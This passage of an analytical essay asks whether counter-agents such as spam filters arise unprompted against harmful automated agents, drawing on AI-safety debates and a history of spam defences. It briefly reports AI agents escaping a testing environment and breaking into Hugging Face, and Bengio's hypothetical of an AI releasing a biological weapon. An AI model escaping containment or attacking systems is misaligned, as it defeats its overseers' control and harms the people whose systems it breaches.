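# Do Automated Defences Reliably Emerge Against Harmful Automated Agents?

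## The claim that defenders will appear, and what it assumes

A harmful automated agent is software that acts without a person directing each step and does damage, whether or not its owner intends the damage. Examples that long predate the current interest in AI include programs that send spam (unsolicited bulk messages), worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help) and botnets (many hijacked machines or accounts under one operator's direction). The newest examples are AI agents, which use language models to browse, write code and operate other software. They can do harm on a criminal's orders or through an error.

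A counter-agent is software, such as a spam filter, that automatically detects, blocks, removes or repairs what harmful automated agents do. Many people who write about technology expect counter-agents to follow harmful agents more or less as a matter of course. A government or company that expects this has less reason to pay for defences early or to hold back a system that others could misuse.

### Who makes the claim

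The simplest version of the claim comes from journalism. *The bot population bomb*, a February 2026 list of predictions from Axios, forecast that people would soon use AI agents to attack systems for data and ransom. It also forecast that swarms of defending agents "will emerge in response", but did not explain what would produce them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted in an interview with TIME in January 2024 that defenders would appear. He said that if somebody builds a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, there will be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as there are police and armies. He argued that the good side stays ahead because open research lets society at large progress faster than the people who would misuse the technology. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of freely available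 AI. LeCun answered that many Americans already own very powerful weapons. Neither of them mentioned that governments set up police forces and armies and taxpayers fund them, so the analogy, if it holds, supports a defence that somebody organises.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less, so long as everyone has access to similar generations of models, TIME reported in 2024. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, replied that not all large actors are benevolent. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *What Cybersecurity Teaches Us About Surviving AI* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, thinks defences will keep pace with AI threats because security experts share what they learn from breaches, along with patches (software updates that close security flaws).

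Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, made the fullest case, arguing from the historical record that there is little change in how easy it is to take or destroy something compared with how easy it is to protect it. Computing has become cheaper by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor taken over the world. Sequencing a human genome has become cheaper by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, war deaths per head of population varied greatly from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok tentatively suggested that attackers must also defend what they hold, so a technology that favours attack need not change the balance of power much.

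A later post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), supplied a better mechanism. Tabarrok compares forecasts of runaway attack with past forecasts that oil depletion would lead to collapse. Both extrapolate one trend and leave out how other people will adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it far easier to shoot a president, and the Secret Service responded with an armoured car and protective glass. Suppose that $10,000 worth of drones can destroy an aircraft carrier worth $10 billion. The navy will buy any protection that works and costs less than its carriers are worth. If an attack threatens value *V*, and the cheapest effective defence costs *c*, the defender loses no more than the smaller of the two. As *V* rises, more defences become worth buying, and the balance partly corrects itself.

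The strongest form of the claim is that whenever harmful automated agents threaten something of value, people who stand to lose it, or people of goodwill, will build counter-agents without anyone having planned it. Under this claim, they will also do so soon enough and widely enough to keep the damage tolerable.

Tabarrok's mechanism does support this, but the carrier is a convenient example because one owner, the navy, both bears the loss and pays for the defence. If a million people each stand to lose ten dollars, a $100,000 defence is well worth buying as a group, but no individual has reason to buy it alone. The reasoning also assumes that some defence cheaper than *V* exists and that the navy finds it before the carriers sink. And the ceiling is not very reassuring when *c* is only a little below *V*.

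### The replies

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often debated LeCun, addresses the version of the argument in which everyone has a powerful AI and the good AIs win because good people outnumber bad ones. He finds several flaws in it. An owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well. A majority of good systems may fail to defeat a minority of rogue ones, because defenders may not discover countermeasures in time. Most importantly, the attacker can choose to strike where attack is easiest. Bengio's example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Human attackers have held back from such weapons partly for fear of infecting themselves, but an AI trying to eliminate humanity would not have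 that fear.

Bengio is writing about systems at or beyond human ability, but the point about choice also applies to spam, even though the biological example does not. Someone who sends a million fraudulent messages needs only one weak filter and can look for it.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Tabarrok in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), on the forum LessWrong. O'Keefe argues that war deaths do not measure the offence-defence balance, which is a relation between two particular parties over a particular territory. An era that favours defence can be deadlier because its wars last longer, as the First World War did. O'Keefe's main objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough, even if the long-run balance is perfectly stable. Many states in history have destroyed or permanently subjugated others, and the victor's later need to defend itself did not help the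 losers. O'Keefe also doubts that Tabarrok's explanation extends to conflict between people and machines. An AI that poisoned the atmosphere would be exploiting a weakness it did not share, so it would have no such weakness of its own to defend.

O'Keefe's objection has little force for milder harms, from which victims can recover, and a great deal for irreversible ones, which are also the harms that most worry Bengio. An inbox is still usable after a bad week of spam, but a company whose customer records have been stolen cannot make them secret again, however good its later defences are.

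Other critics agree that the world needs automated defence but deny that it will emerge on its own. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, writes that building it "will not happen by itself", because the industry spends far more on capability than on safety. Nouri wants the US government to fund the research, test the products and help small utilities and schools adopt them. Axios was also more cautious seven months after its unqualified prediction. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, report a broad view among executives and researchers that AI must police AI, but add that this will not happen automatically and that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on choices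 about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. If that is right, poor choices could shift the balance towards attack.

### Where a defence comes from

Much of this disagreement is about how defences originate, which the word "emerge" leaves unclear. A defence emerges unprompted if people build a counter-agent out of their own interest or goodwill, without a mandate, subsidy or coordinated plan. It is sponsored if a government, foundation or group of firms paid for it or organised the work, and mandated if a law or regulator required it. Real cases do not always fit a single category.

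If a volunteer writes a program that undoes vandalism on a public website, its emergence is unprompted because nobody told the volunteer to write it. This is true even though the site's community has to approve the program and may set strict rules for it. If the site's owner later pays for the servers, the program's upkeep becomes sponsored, but its origin is still unsponsored.

An antivirus company also counts as unprompted, even though it works for profit, because the definition includes self-interest and a customer's payment is not a subsidy. But if an insurer or regulator requires firms to run the software, installing it does not count as unprompted, although inventing it still does.

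The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, is harder to classify. Its entrants built AI systems to find flaws in real software, and Bengio and colleagues report that one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. The teams presumably entered voluntarily, and their systems drew on conventional security tools. But the contest counts as sponsored, because it gives no reason to think the defence would have appeared at about the same time without DARPA's push. Nouri cites it as a model for public funding.

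Nvidia's open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and, if necessary, quarantining them is harder to classify. Huang announced it in September 2026 amid alarm over a large number of AI security incidents, and more than 100 companies took part, according to Bomey and Sabin. Although the companies have an obvious commercial interest, a hundred companies working on one platform have a coordinated plan, which rules out unprompted emergence on the definition above. This may look strict, but the claim under test is that nobody needs to organise the defence.

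Redesign can protect a system without a counter-agent, by changing its rules, defaults or structure to remove an opportunity for harm, so that nobody has to catch each attack. For example, a forum could stop new accounts from posting links instead of running a counter-agent that deletes fraudulent links as they appear. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the way to stop fast attacks is to harden networks in advance rather than set AI against AI. Tabarrok's protective glass also looks more like redesign than like a counter-agent. The economic argument implies only that people will spend money on some kind of protection, which need not be a defending agent.

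### Seven premises

For harmful agents to meet adequate counter-agents without anyone arranging it, all of the following have to be true.

1. Someone has a motive to build the defence. Victims want protection, but each may lose too little to pay for it, and the people with the skill to build it may lose nothing. The working defences that Nouri mentions, fraud detection at banks and phishing filters at large e-mail providers, belong to firms that suffer when the attacks succeed.

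2. That party has permission and access to act. Attackers enter other people's machines without asking. A defender who did the same in order to remove a worm could be breaking the law, and an outsider who wants to find fake accounts on a private platform may not be able to see the data.

3. Defenders can recognise harmful agents, and still can as those agents change. Mistakes are costly here. A false positive is a harmless message, edit, program or account that a defence treats as harmful. The base rate is the share of all cases that really are harmful, and it decides how many alarms are false: if one account in a thousand is a bot, a detector that wrongly flags one genuine account in a hundred will raise about ten false alarms for every bot it catches.

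4. The defence works in time. It has to exist before the harm becomes severe, and after that it has to act quickly enough to matter in each attack.

5. The people at risk install it. A patch does nothing for a machine that never receives it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI security tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors, while attackers face no such constraint. This is an asymmetry, a lasting difference between attacker and defender in cost, information, speed or permitted error.

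6. Defenders have tools as good as the attackers'. This was Zuckerberg's condition, and it can fail in odd ways. When OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the guardrails on American models hampered Hugging Face's investigation and it turned to a Chinese one, Bomey and Sabin report. Equal tools may not mean equal results either: in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment on both sides favours attackers at low levels and defenders at high ones.

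7. The defence does less harm than it prevents. A filter can discard a job offer, and a security program with deep access to a computer can disable it. Bengio's remark about goodwill applies to defenders as well: a counter-agent can become a harmful automated agent without its owner intending it.

Tabarrok's mechanism supports some of these premises more than others. When more value is at stake, defenders have a stronger motive and more money for tools and installation. Money helps much less with getting permission, or with a bot that behaves exactly as a person would.

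The number of premises also matters. If each of the seven held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all seven would hold in 0.9⁷ of cases, or slightly under half. The true figure could be much higher because the premises are not independent. A defender with a strong motive, for example, will also work harder at recognition and installation. Still, finding every premise plausible does not by itself justify confidence in the conclusion.

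### What "reliably" requires

Without a time limit, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a missing defence has not appeared yet. A test of the claim should therefore measure the lag between the first serious harm and working protection, which has three parts. The recognition lag lasts until people see that the harm needs a defence. The invention lag then lasts until a working defence exists, and the deployment lag until most of those exposed are using it. If recognition takes one year, invention two and deployment seven, the total lag is ten years, although the inventor may well announce a working defence after three.

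A lag is short enough if protection arrives before the harm becomes severe or irreversible, so the acceptable length depends on the harm. A decade of nuisance advertising is bearable, but a worm that spreads in minutes can do most of its damage before anyone identifies it. "Reliably" means that protection arrives in time in the great majority of serious cases, for most of the people exposed, and through counter-agents that nobody had to commission or require. The attacks need not stop. Tabarrok never said that they would, and a defence succeeds if it keeps a nuisance at a tolerable level.

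Several kinds of evidence would count against the claim. One is a serious harm that went on for years while people who could have built a counter-agent had no reason or no permission to do so. Another is a harm that subsided only after a subsidy, a law or a redesign. A working counter-agent would also count against the claim if most of those at risk never used it, or if it did more damage than the agents it was fighting. Neither a single successful attack nor the existence of a defensive product proves much.

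The historical record is also biased in both directions. Online services that bots overwhelm may close, so the services left to study are those that found some defence, which makes defences look more reliable than they are. The news covers worms that get through but not those that filters stop, so failures are easier to find than successes. Both biases are hard to correct for, and a count of famous incidents would suffer from both.

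## Motive: e-mail filters built by those who received the spam

A counter-agent can emerge only if somebody wants to build it, and that motive is easiest to find among those who receive spam. Users lose time to every junk message, and providers pay to carry and store it. Users can also discard whatever arrives, and providers can refuse mail at their own servers, without the sender's consent or a regulator's order. Because both the motive and the means are present, a failure of defences to emerge unprompted against spam would have left little reason to expect them elsewhere.

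Spam filters did appear, and they still work. But they took about nine years, and for several of those years few people adopted a usable filter that already existed.

### Complaints, then cancelbots

The first spam may have been a message sent in early May 1978 over ARPANET, the US government network that preceded the internet. Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, wanted to invite the network's west-coast users to see a new machine, so a colleague e-mailed all those listed in the printed directory. By 4 May the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, had received several complaints. It told users that the message had broken the rule reserving ARPANET for official business, and it complained to Thuerk's boss. Templeton writes in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* that this hostile reaction probably kept spam from coming back for many years. Nobody wrote a filter,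 because one agency ran the whole network and could discipline every user.

Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, had no such owner. On 12 April 1994, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US "green card" lottery in almost 6,000 groups in under 90 minutes, according to *Cu Digest, #6.89* (Computer underground Digest, 1994). Templeton writes that a simple script posted the advertisement, so this was a harmful automated agent. The lawyers paid $30 a month for their account, and the sites that stored the copies bore the rest of the cost. The complaints caused at least 15 crashes at the lawyers' provider, which closed the account. Siegel later said that the postings had earned more than $100,000, but nobody the reporter spoke to took the claim seriously.

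When the pair posted again in June, a Norwegian named Arnt Gulbrandsen began erasing their messages within minutes. He used a cancelbot, a program that exploits Usenet's delete command. Only a message's author is supposed to cancel it, so the cancelbot forges the author's identity. Goldman, in *War of the Cancelbots!*, traces the device to 1993, when a microbiology professor, Richard DePew, wrote one to remove anonymous postings from science groups. It ran for twelve hours and cancelled one message before it began to malfunction. Goldman also notes that the name "bot" overstated the automation, since a person still had to start each round of cancellations.

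The best-known canceller was an anonymous volunteer called Cancelmoose. *Law in Cyberspace* (Wittes, 1995) reports that Cancelmoose judged messages by the number of copies and never by their content, published a justification with a copy of the original, and let any site ignore the cancellation. Most users who expressed a view approved, although other people soon used the same method to silence critics.

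A working defence appeared on Usenet about two months after the first serious harm. Deployment took almost no time because one volunteer's cancellations reached every site that honoured them, but sites that received this free protection had little reason to install their own. By April 1998 Chris Lewis, one of the most active cancellers, estimated that spam and the messages cancelling it made up 80% of Usenet traffic. He and some forty other volunteers were working unpaid, out of goodwill, for internet providers that could have afforded to do the work themselves. They went on strike to make the providers do their share. The strike lasted two weeks and not every volunteer joined, but some smaller providers did start to filter.

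### Blocklists, and a filter that did not spread

E-mail defences developed differently because they mostly protected whoever installed them. In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of network addresses that had sent them spam. Levine writes that word spread and they started distributing the list in a form that let a router block all traffic from those addresses. Many network managers wanted to block only the mail. Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, credits Eric Ziegast, then at Vixie's company, with solving this and dates the solution to 3 October 1997. While tidying up the company's mail configuration, Ziegast put the list into the Domain Name System, the directory computers use to find one another, and wrote a four-line rule that let a mail server look up each sender.

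This is among the clearest cases of a defence emerging unprompted. The engineers built a blocklist for their own servers, and sharing it took little effort. But a blocklist filters mail by the sending machine, regardless of the message's content, so spammers can switch to an unlisted machine, and honest users of a listed one have their mail blocked.

A filter that did analyse the message itself followed within a year. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), from Stanford and Microsoft, trained a program on mail that a user had already sorted, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. The program learned which words and other features were typical of junk, then estimated the probability that a new message was junk. The team knew that losing a real message is much worse than seeing a junk one, so the program discarded a message only if that probability exceeded 99.9%. If *L* is the harm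 of losing a legitimate message and *S* is the harm of reading a junk one, discarding a message with junk probability *p* is worthwhile when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. A threshold of 0.999 therefore treats a lost message as 999 times as bad as a piece of junk.

In the most realistic test, Sahami and colleagues trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one user's past year and ran it on the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages (80%) and misfiled 3 of the 177 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. One of the three was junk that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories that didn't much interest the user. The team concluded that the technology was ready for use. One week of one user's mail is a small sample, but the conclusion was reasonable.

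Few people took it up. In *Spam*, a history of the subject, Brunton (2013) puts much of the blame on false positives. Another early Bayesian filter wrongly caught 1.16% of legitimate mail, compared with 0.03% for the filter that the programmer Paul Graham made famous four years later. Someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about four a week at the first rate and about one every two months at the second. Presentation mattered too. The earlier researchers wrote for academic workshops, while Graham posted a chatty essay that included code, and programmers on other projects were adapting the method within days.

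Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, gives the simpler explanation that spam grew until people started paying serious attention to it. He points out that Apple and Microsoft had been working on statistical filters for some time, and that two open-source programs that could do the job had existed for years. The growth of spam probably explains more than the essay's style does, since large companies usually notice such a problem without a blog post. It also fits Tabarrok's argument that people buy more defence as the threatened value rises. On that reading, people already had a motive to build filters in 1998, but it was still too weak.

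### How Graham's filter works

Many filters in use before 2002 looked for features that a programmer had picked out by hand. SpamAssassin, which Justin Mason released in 2001, gave a message points for each suspicious feature and added them up. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending six months on software of this kind. It worked well at first, when looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they caught more legitimate mail. He then tried letting the program find the features itself.

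1. The user sorts old mail into spam and legitimate mail. Graham had about 4,000 messages of each.
2. The program splits every message into words and word-like fragments, including the technical headers and the hidden formatting code, and counts how often each one occurs in each pile.
3. It gives each word a spam probability. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, the probability is (*b*/*B*) ÷ (*g*/*G* + *b*/*B*). Graham doubled *g* to protect legitimate mail, ignored very rare words, and kept every result between 0.01 and 0.99.
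4. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction. A word it has never seen gets 0.4.
5. It combines the fifteen numbers into one and treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

Suppose "cash" occurs 200 times in 1,000 spam messages and 3 times in 500 legitimate ones. Its spam probability is 0.2 ÷ (0.006 + 0.2), or 0.971. Graham's doubling of the legitimate count lowers this to 0.943.

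The combining formula for *n* words is

P = p₁p₂…pₙ ÷ [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

Suppose a message has only three telling words, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.2. The product of these probabilities is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1782, and the product of their complements is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0008. P is then 0.1782 ÷ (0.1782 + 0.0008), or about 0.996, so the filter discards the message.

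A word with probability 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 99, one with 0.9 multiplies them by 9, and an innocent one with 0.2 divides them by 4. Together they give odds of about 223 to 1. Adding two very innocent words, at 0.01 each, would divide the odds by 99 twice and bring P down to about 0.02. Graham shows a real spam that escaped this way because it happened to mention several programming languages he used and a friend's surname.

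The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. "Special" and "offers" tend to appear together, so the formula counts what is nearly one clue as two. This pushes most results close to 0 or 1, which is one reason the exact threshold hardly matters. The formula also starts from even odds that a message is spam, whatever the real share of spam in the user's mail. Brunton recounts that Tim Peters, a programmer who worked through the mathematics soon after the essay appeared, said Graham had pulled his formulas "out of thin air". Peters and others then improved them.

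Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and produced no false positives. He trained and tested it on his own mail, which he reasonably defended by arguing that everyone should have a personal filter. But even with no false positives in about 4,000 legitimate messages, the filter's true false-positive rate could have been as high as about one in 1,300. Graham was also an unusually good subject, because he corrected the filter diligently and wrote about programming in a vocabulary that spammers did not share. Brunton argues that ordinary users, who sort their mail carelessly or share one filter with a whole organisation, would see more errors.

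### How long it took

By December 2002 more than 30 statistical filters were available. Graham wrote that month that Apple and Microsoft's MSN already had theirs and that AOL was reportedly testing one. Mozilla's free mail program gained basic junk classification early in the development of version 1.3. The trade article *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) dated a dramatic change in the fight against spam to the publication of Graham's first essay in August 2002. If filters covered most mailboxes by about the end of 2003, which is an estimate, the lags can be calculated using two different definitions of a working defence.

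| First defence that worked | Recognition lag | Invention lag | Deployment lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1998 filter of Sahami and colleagues | 3 years (1994–97) | 1 year (1997–98) | 5 years (1998–2003) | 9 years |
| The 2002 filter of Graham | 3 years (1994–97) | 5 years (1997–2002) | 1 year (2002–03) | 9 years |

The total delay is the same in both rows, and only its place changes. If the 1998 filter was good enough, we need to explain why people didn't use it for four years. If it wasn't, a fairly simple piece of statistics took five years to get right, even though plenty of programmers were annoyed enough to try.

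The starting date is debatable. Counting from the 1994 posting gives a delay of nine years, but that posting was on Usenet, and counting from the e-mail blocklist of 1997 gives six. Counting from 1978 gives twenty-five, but one unwelcome invitation was hardly a serious harm. A delay of six or nine years was tolerable because spam was a nuisance that users could delete by hand in the meantime.

### What spam earns and what it costs

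The case for filters was economic from the beginning. Graham estimated that at best 15 people per million responded to spam, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spam could still be profitable at that rate because sending it cost almost nothing. One spammer told a newspaper that he charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, or $88 per million. Graham reasoned that if filters stopped 99% of the messages, a mailing worth $22,000 to the advertiser would be worth $220, and nobody would send it.

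For *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a botnet called Storm to measure what spam earned. They changed the links in some of the advertisements it was sending to lead to their own imitation pharmacy site, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money. In 26 days the botnet sent about 350 million of these messages, which led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or one for every 12.5 million messages.

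Sending those messages at $88 per million would have cost about $30,800, more than eleven times what they brought in. A spammer who hired a mailing service would therefore have gone out of business, much as Graham hoped. The owner of a botnet uses other people's computers and electricity, so can stay in business with one sale per 12.5 million messages. Kanich and colleagues saw only a small part of Storm's traffic, from which they estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy sales. That estimate is based on 28 customers, so it could be very inaccurate.

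Spam costs society far more than it earns. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including users' time and the money that firms spent on servers and filtering. They estimated the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised for at around $200 million. That is about $100 in costs for each dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if the cost estimate also covered the whole world.

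A million people who each spend a second deleting a spam message lose about 280 hours in total, but that loss, unlike Tabarrok's carrier, has no single owner. The small losses add up for a large mail provider, which pays for storage for tens of millions of mailboxes, receives the complaints and can lose customers to a rival with a cleaner inbox. It can also protect all of its users by changing its own servers. If everyone had run a private mail server, enthusiasts like Graham would still have built filters, but it is much less clear that most people would have got one.

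### How spammers adapted

Spammers evaded keyword lists by changing their spelling, writing "V1agra" for example. This backfires against a filter that learns, because the misspelling appears only in spam and soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Padding a message with random dictionary words does little, since rare words are neutral and the filter uses only the fifteen most telling words.

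Spammers then began cutting up novels and poems that were freely available online and mixing the fragments into their messages, because these texts contain the common words that people use in real mail. Brunton points out that just deleting such a message trained the filter to treat it as legitimate, while marking it as spam trained the filter to associate ordinary words such as "laughed" with spam, which made later false positives more likely. Spammers could exploit this because they can fail millions of times, whereas a user may stop trusting a filter that loses one job offer.

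The larger change was in who sent spam and why. Filters and new laws together ruined the semi-respectable marketers. American law required disclaimers and unsubscribe instructions, whose standard wording was very easy for a filter to learn, so complying with the law made a message less likely to arrive. Brunton describes this as a double bind that left spamming to criminals. They did not need disclaimers, and they could earn thousands of dollars from one stolen bank login, where a marketer might have made ten dollars. They also sent far more spam, using hijacked machines.

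Brunton treats these developments as largely a consequence of the filters. That is plausible, but it probably overstates the filters' role in the rise of botnets, which criminals would have found useful anyway once millions of poorly protected home computers were online all day. Most users saw much less spam, but what reached them was more likely to be dangerous, so the counter-agents did not restore the conditions that existed before 1994.

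### Two forecasts

In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham predicted that spammers would give up if everyone had as much spam filtered out as he did. Spammers were sending him about 45 emails a day at the time, and roughly one a week reached his inbox. The one serious obstacle he saw was that the few people who respond to spam were also the least likely to train a filter, so he urged AOL and Microsoft to ship filters that required no effort from the user.

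*Arms Race*, a post on a programmer's website, made the opposite forecast, that Bayesian filters would be "largely useless" three months after a major provider installed them on its servers. It argued that every anti-spam technique so far had gone through the same cycle, in which early adopters got wonderful results, a major internet provider took the technique up, spammers found a way round it and told one another, and the defenders eventually abandoned it for something new.

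That prediction was clearly wrong. According to Brunton, Hotmail and Gmail still used heavily modified Bayesian filters a decade after the essay, alongside many other techniques. Spammers did counter-attack, as the post expected, but the post assumed that the defence would not adapt too. A filter that retrains on each day's mail does adapt, and the defenders could add to it without replacing it.

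Graham correctly predicted that people would see less spam, but spam did not stop, as he thought it might. According to Brunton, spam's share of mail before filtering was three or four times as large by 2013 as the 20% that one user had received in 1998. The large providers did turn filters on by default, so a lack of default filtering does not explain Graham's error. Suppose a fraction *r* of messages gets a response, each response is worth *v*, and each message costs *c* to send. Spam pays if *rv* is greater than *c*. Graham expected filters to cut *r* by a factor of 100 or more, and he treated *v* and *c* as roughly fixed. He wrote elsewhere that spammers were already operating at capacity. But fraud raised *v* and botnets lowered *c*, so spam remained profitable.

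### Spam written by language models

Spam still made up a little under half of the world's e-mail in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky. Google says that Gmail keeps more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) and malicious software out of inboxes. Google has also said that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If exactly 0.1% gets through, that is about 15 million messages a day. The percentage also does not measure how much legitimate mail the filter blocks by mistake, which was the error that held back the first Bayesian filters.

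Barracuda (2025), in *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI*, reported that language models had written 51% of the spam its products detected in April 2025. The figure was 14% for targeted messages in which a criminal poses as a colleague or manager to obtain money. Barracuda, which sells e-mail security, and researchers at Columbia University trained a program to recognise machine-written text. They checked it against mail from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, assuming that people had written nearly all of it. The sample consists of spam that Barracuda caught, so it cannot show whether machine-written spam evades detection more often than spam written by people.

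Wording may become a weaker clue. Graham originally argued that spammers can disguise everything except their message, which has to sound like a sales pitch. But by 2002 he had already come across advertisements for a dating service written as notes from a woman who wanted to meet the reader, and he admitted that some were statistically indistinguishable from real mail. A language model can write such a note for any product or fraud, and a different one for each recipient.

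The remaining evidence is outside the text, such as the link, the technical headers, the sender's history and checks of the sender's identity. Providers can use this evidence much better than their customers can. When a new link arrives in a million mailboxes within an hour, a large provider can see the pattern even if every message is worded differently, while a programmer filtering only his own mail, as Graham did, would see the link once.

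## Changing how e-mail is sent and paid for

Filters kept spam out of inboxes without making it harder to send. *homeless vikings*, Josephsen's 2006 history of the contest, reports that spam had reached 55 billion messages a day four years after Graham's essay. Filters also did nothing to stop senders from forging their addresses. SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to exchange messages, accepts whatever sender's address the sending machine supplies, much as the post office will carry a letter with any return address.

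Unlike a filter, a redesign changes something that other people also use, so somebody has to persuade or compel them.

### Open relays and what replaced them

In the mid-1990s, many mail servers would pass on a message from anyone to anyone. By 1996, Josephsen writes, complaints and address blocking had driven spammers to these servers, which people soon called open relays. A spammer could send a university's server one message and a list of thousands of recipients, and the university would pay to deliver it to them.

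The remedy was to stop mail servers from relaying strangers' mail by default. Sendmail, then the most widely used mail server program, made this change in version 8.9, released in 1998, though administrators could turn relaying back on. Only the makers of mail software had to agree to the change, and they did so about two years after the abuse began. Administrators received it when they next upgraded, and those who delayed risked being put on a blocklist.

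In 2004, Laurie and Clayton's *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* described insecure mail servers as something spammers had exploited in the past. This is indirect evidence that the new default worked, but spam had kept growing. Spammers had moved on to badly configured proxies, programs that forward traffic for other machines. On a typical day that June, one blocklist showed 1.2 million open proxies of one type and 1.4 million of another. Spammers were also using viruses to take over home computers, and by 2006 about 80% of spam came from hijacked PCs, according to an industry study that Josephsen cites.

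### Postage and law

Hijacked computers also ruined a much more ambitious idea, proposed by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor in 1992, which was to charge senders computing time instead of money for each message. In hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a trial number, and runs them through a scrambling function. It keeps changing the trial number until the output starts with a required number of zeros. Finding a number that works takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it with one. The delay would be barely noticeable to someone who writes ten messages a day, but sending ten million a day would require many computers.

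Laurie and Clayton calculated how long the puzzle would have to take. They first considered a spammer who buys his own machines and spends about a dollar a day on each for hardware, electricity and connection. To make a dollar a day in profit from each machine at a tenth of a cent per message, which spammers had charged in the past, he would have to send 2,000 messages a day from each. A 43-second puzzle would limit each machine to about that number. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, which leaves a reasonable margin.

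The margin shrinks if the spammer uses hijacked computers. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, so limiting spam to 1% of that would mean allowing 250 million spam messages. If a million hijacked machines sent 250 each, every puzzle would have to take 346 seconds (the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 250). The average honest computer would then spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles for its own mail. Many people also switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail, which leaves little time for the puzzles. Using the hourly records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the scheme would obstruct up to 13% of legitimate users.

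The proposal depended on computing time being scarce for spammers, but botnet owners get it free from hijacked machines. CircleID, an internet industry site, reports that Dwork later agreed these machines had made the scheme unusable.

Legislation had a similar weakness. The US CAN-SPAM Act, passed in December 2003, allowed companies to send unsolicited advertising if they identified themselves honestly, gave a postal address and let recipients opt out. It also overrode most of the stricter state laws. The act gave prosecutors a clear offence to charge, but it bound mainly advertisers who were willing to identify themselves. In June 2004, six months after the act took effect, the filtering company Brightmail estimated that 65% of all e-mail was spam. The share might have been higher without the act, but the act did not solve the problem.

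### Brazil closes port 25

A home computer normally hands outgoing mail to its owner's e-mail provider, which delivers it, so the computer seldom needs to contact the recipient's server directly. Traditionally both steps used the same numbered channel, port 25, so an internet company that blocked it to stop spam from hijacked PCs would also have blocked some customers' ordinary mail. Under the redesign, customers submit mail through port 587, which requires a password, and the internet company then blocks port 25 on home connections. The block stops spam sent directly from a hijacked PC before it leaves the company's network, without a filter having to recognise it.

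A technical standard had described port 587 since 1998. *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Souza and Monteiro, 2017) recounts how long Brazil took to adopt it. The account relies on interviews with participants, and its publisher, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), ran the programme, so it is likely to describe the committee's role favourably.

CGI.br's anti-spam task force first met in January 2005. To learn how spammers were using Brazilian networks, its engineers set up ten decoy computers that looked like vulnerable home PCs on volunteers' broadband lines. In 466 days the decoys collected almost 525 million messages. *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Faulhaber and Hoepers, 2013) reports that more than 90% of the spam leaving Brazil had come from abroad. A Brazilian law against spammers would therefore have missed nearly all of them. The foreign spammers used so much of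 the volunteers' upload capacity that the engineers at first had trouble retrieving the decoys' data.

The matter was harder to settle than the engineers expected. They had thought half a dozen meetings with technical staff would be enough, since spam was wasting the telecom companies' bandwidth. But the companies didn't know how many of their customers sent mail through a program that still used port 25. If they blocked the port before the e-mail providers had moved those customers off it, the customers would be unable to send mail and would blame their internet connection. The companies also worried that consumer authorities would treat the block as a breach of contract.

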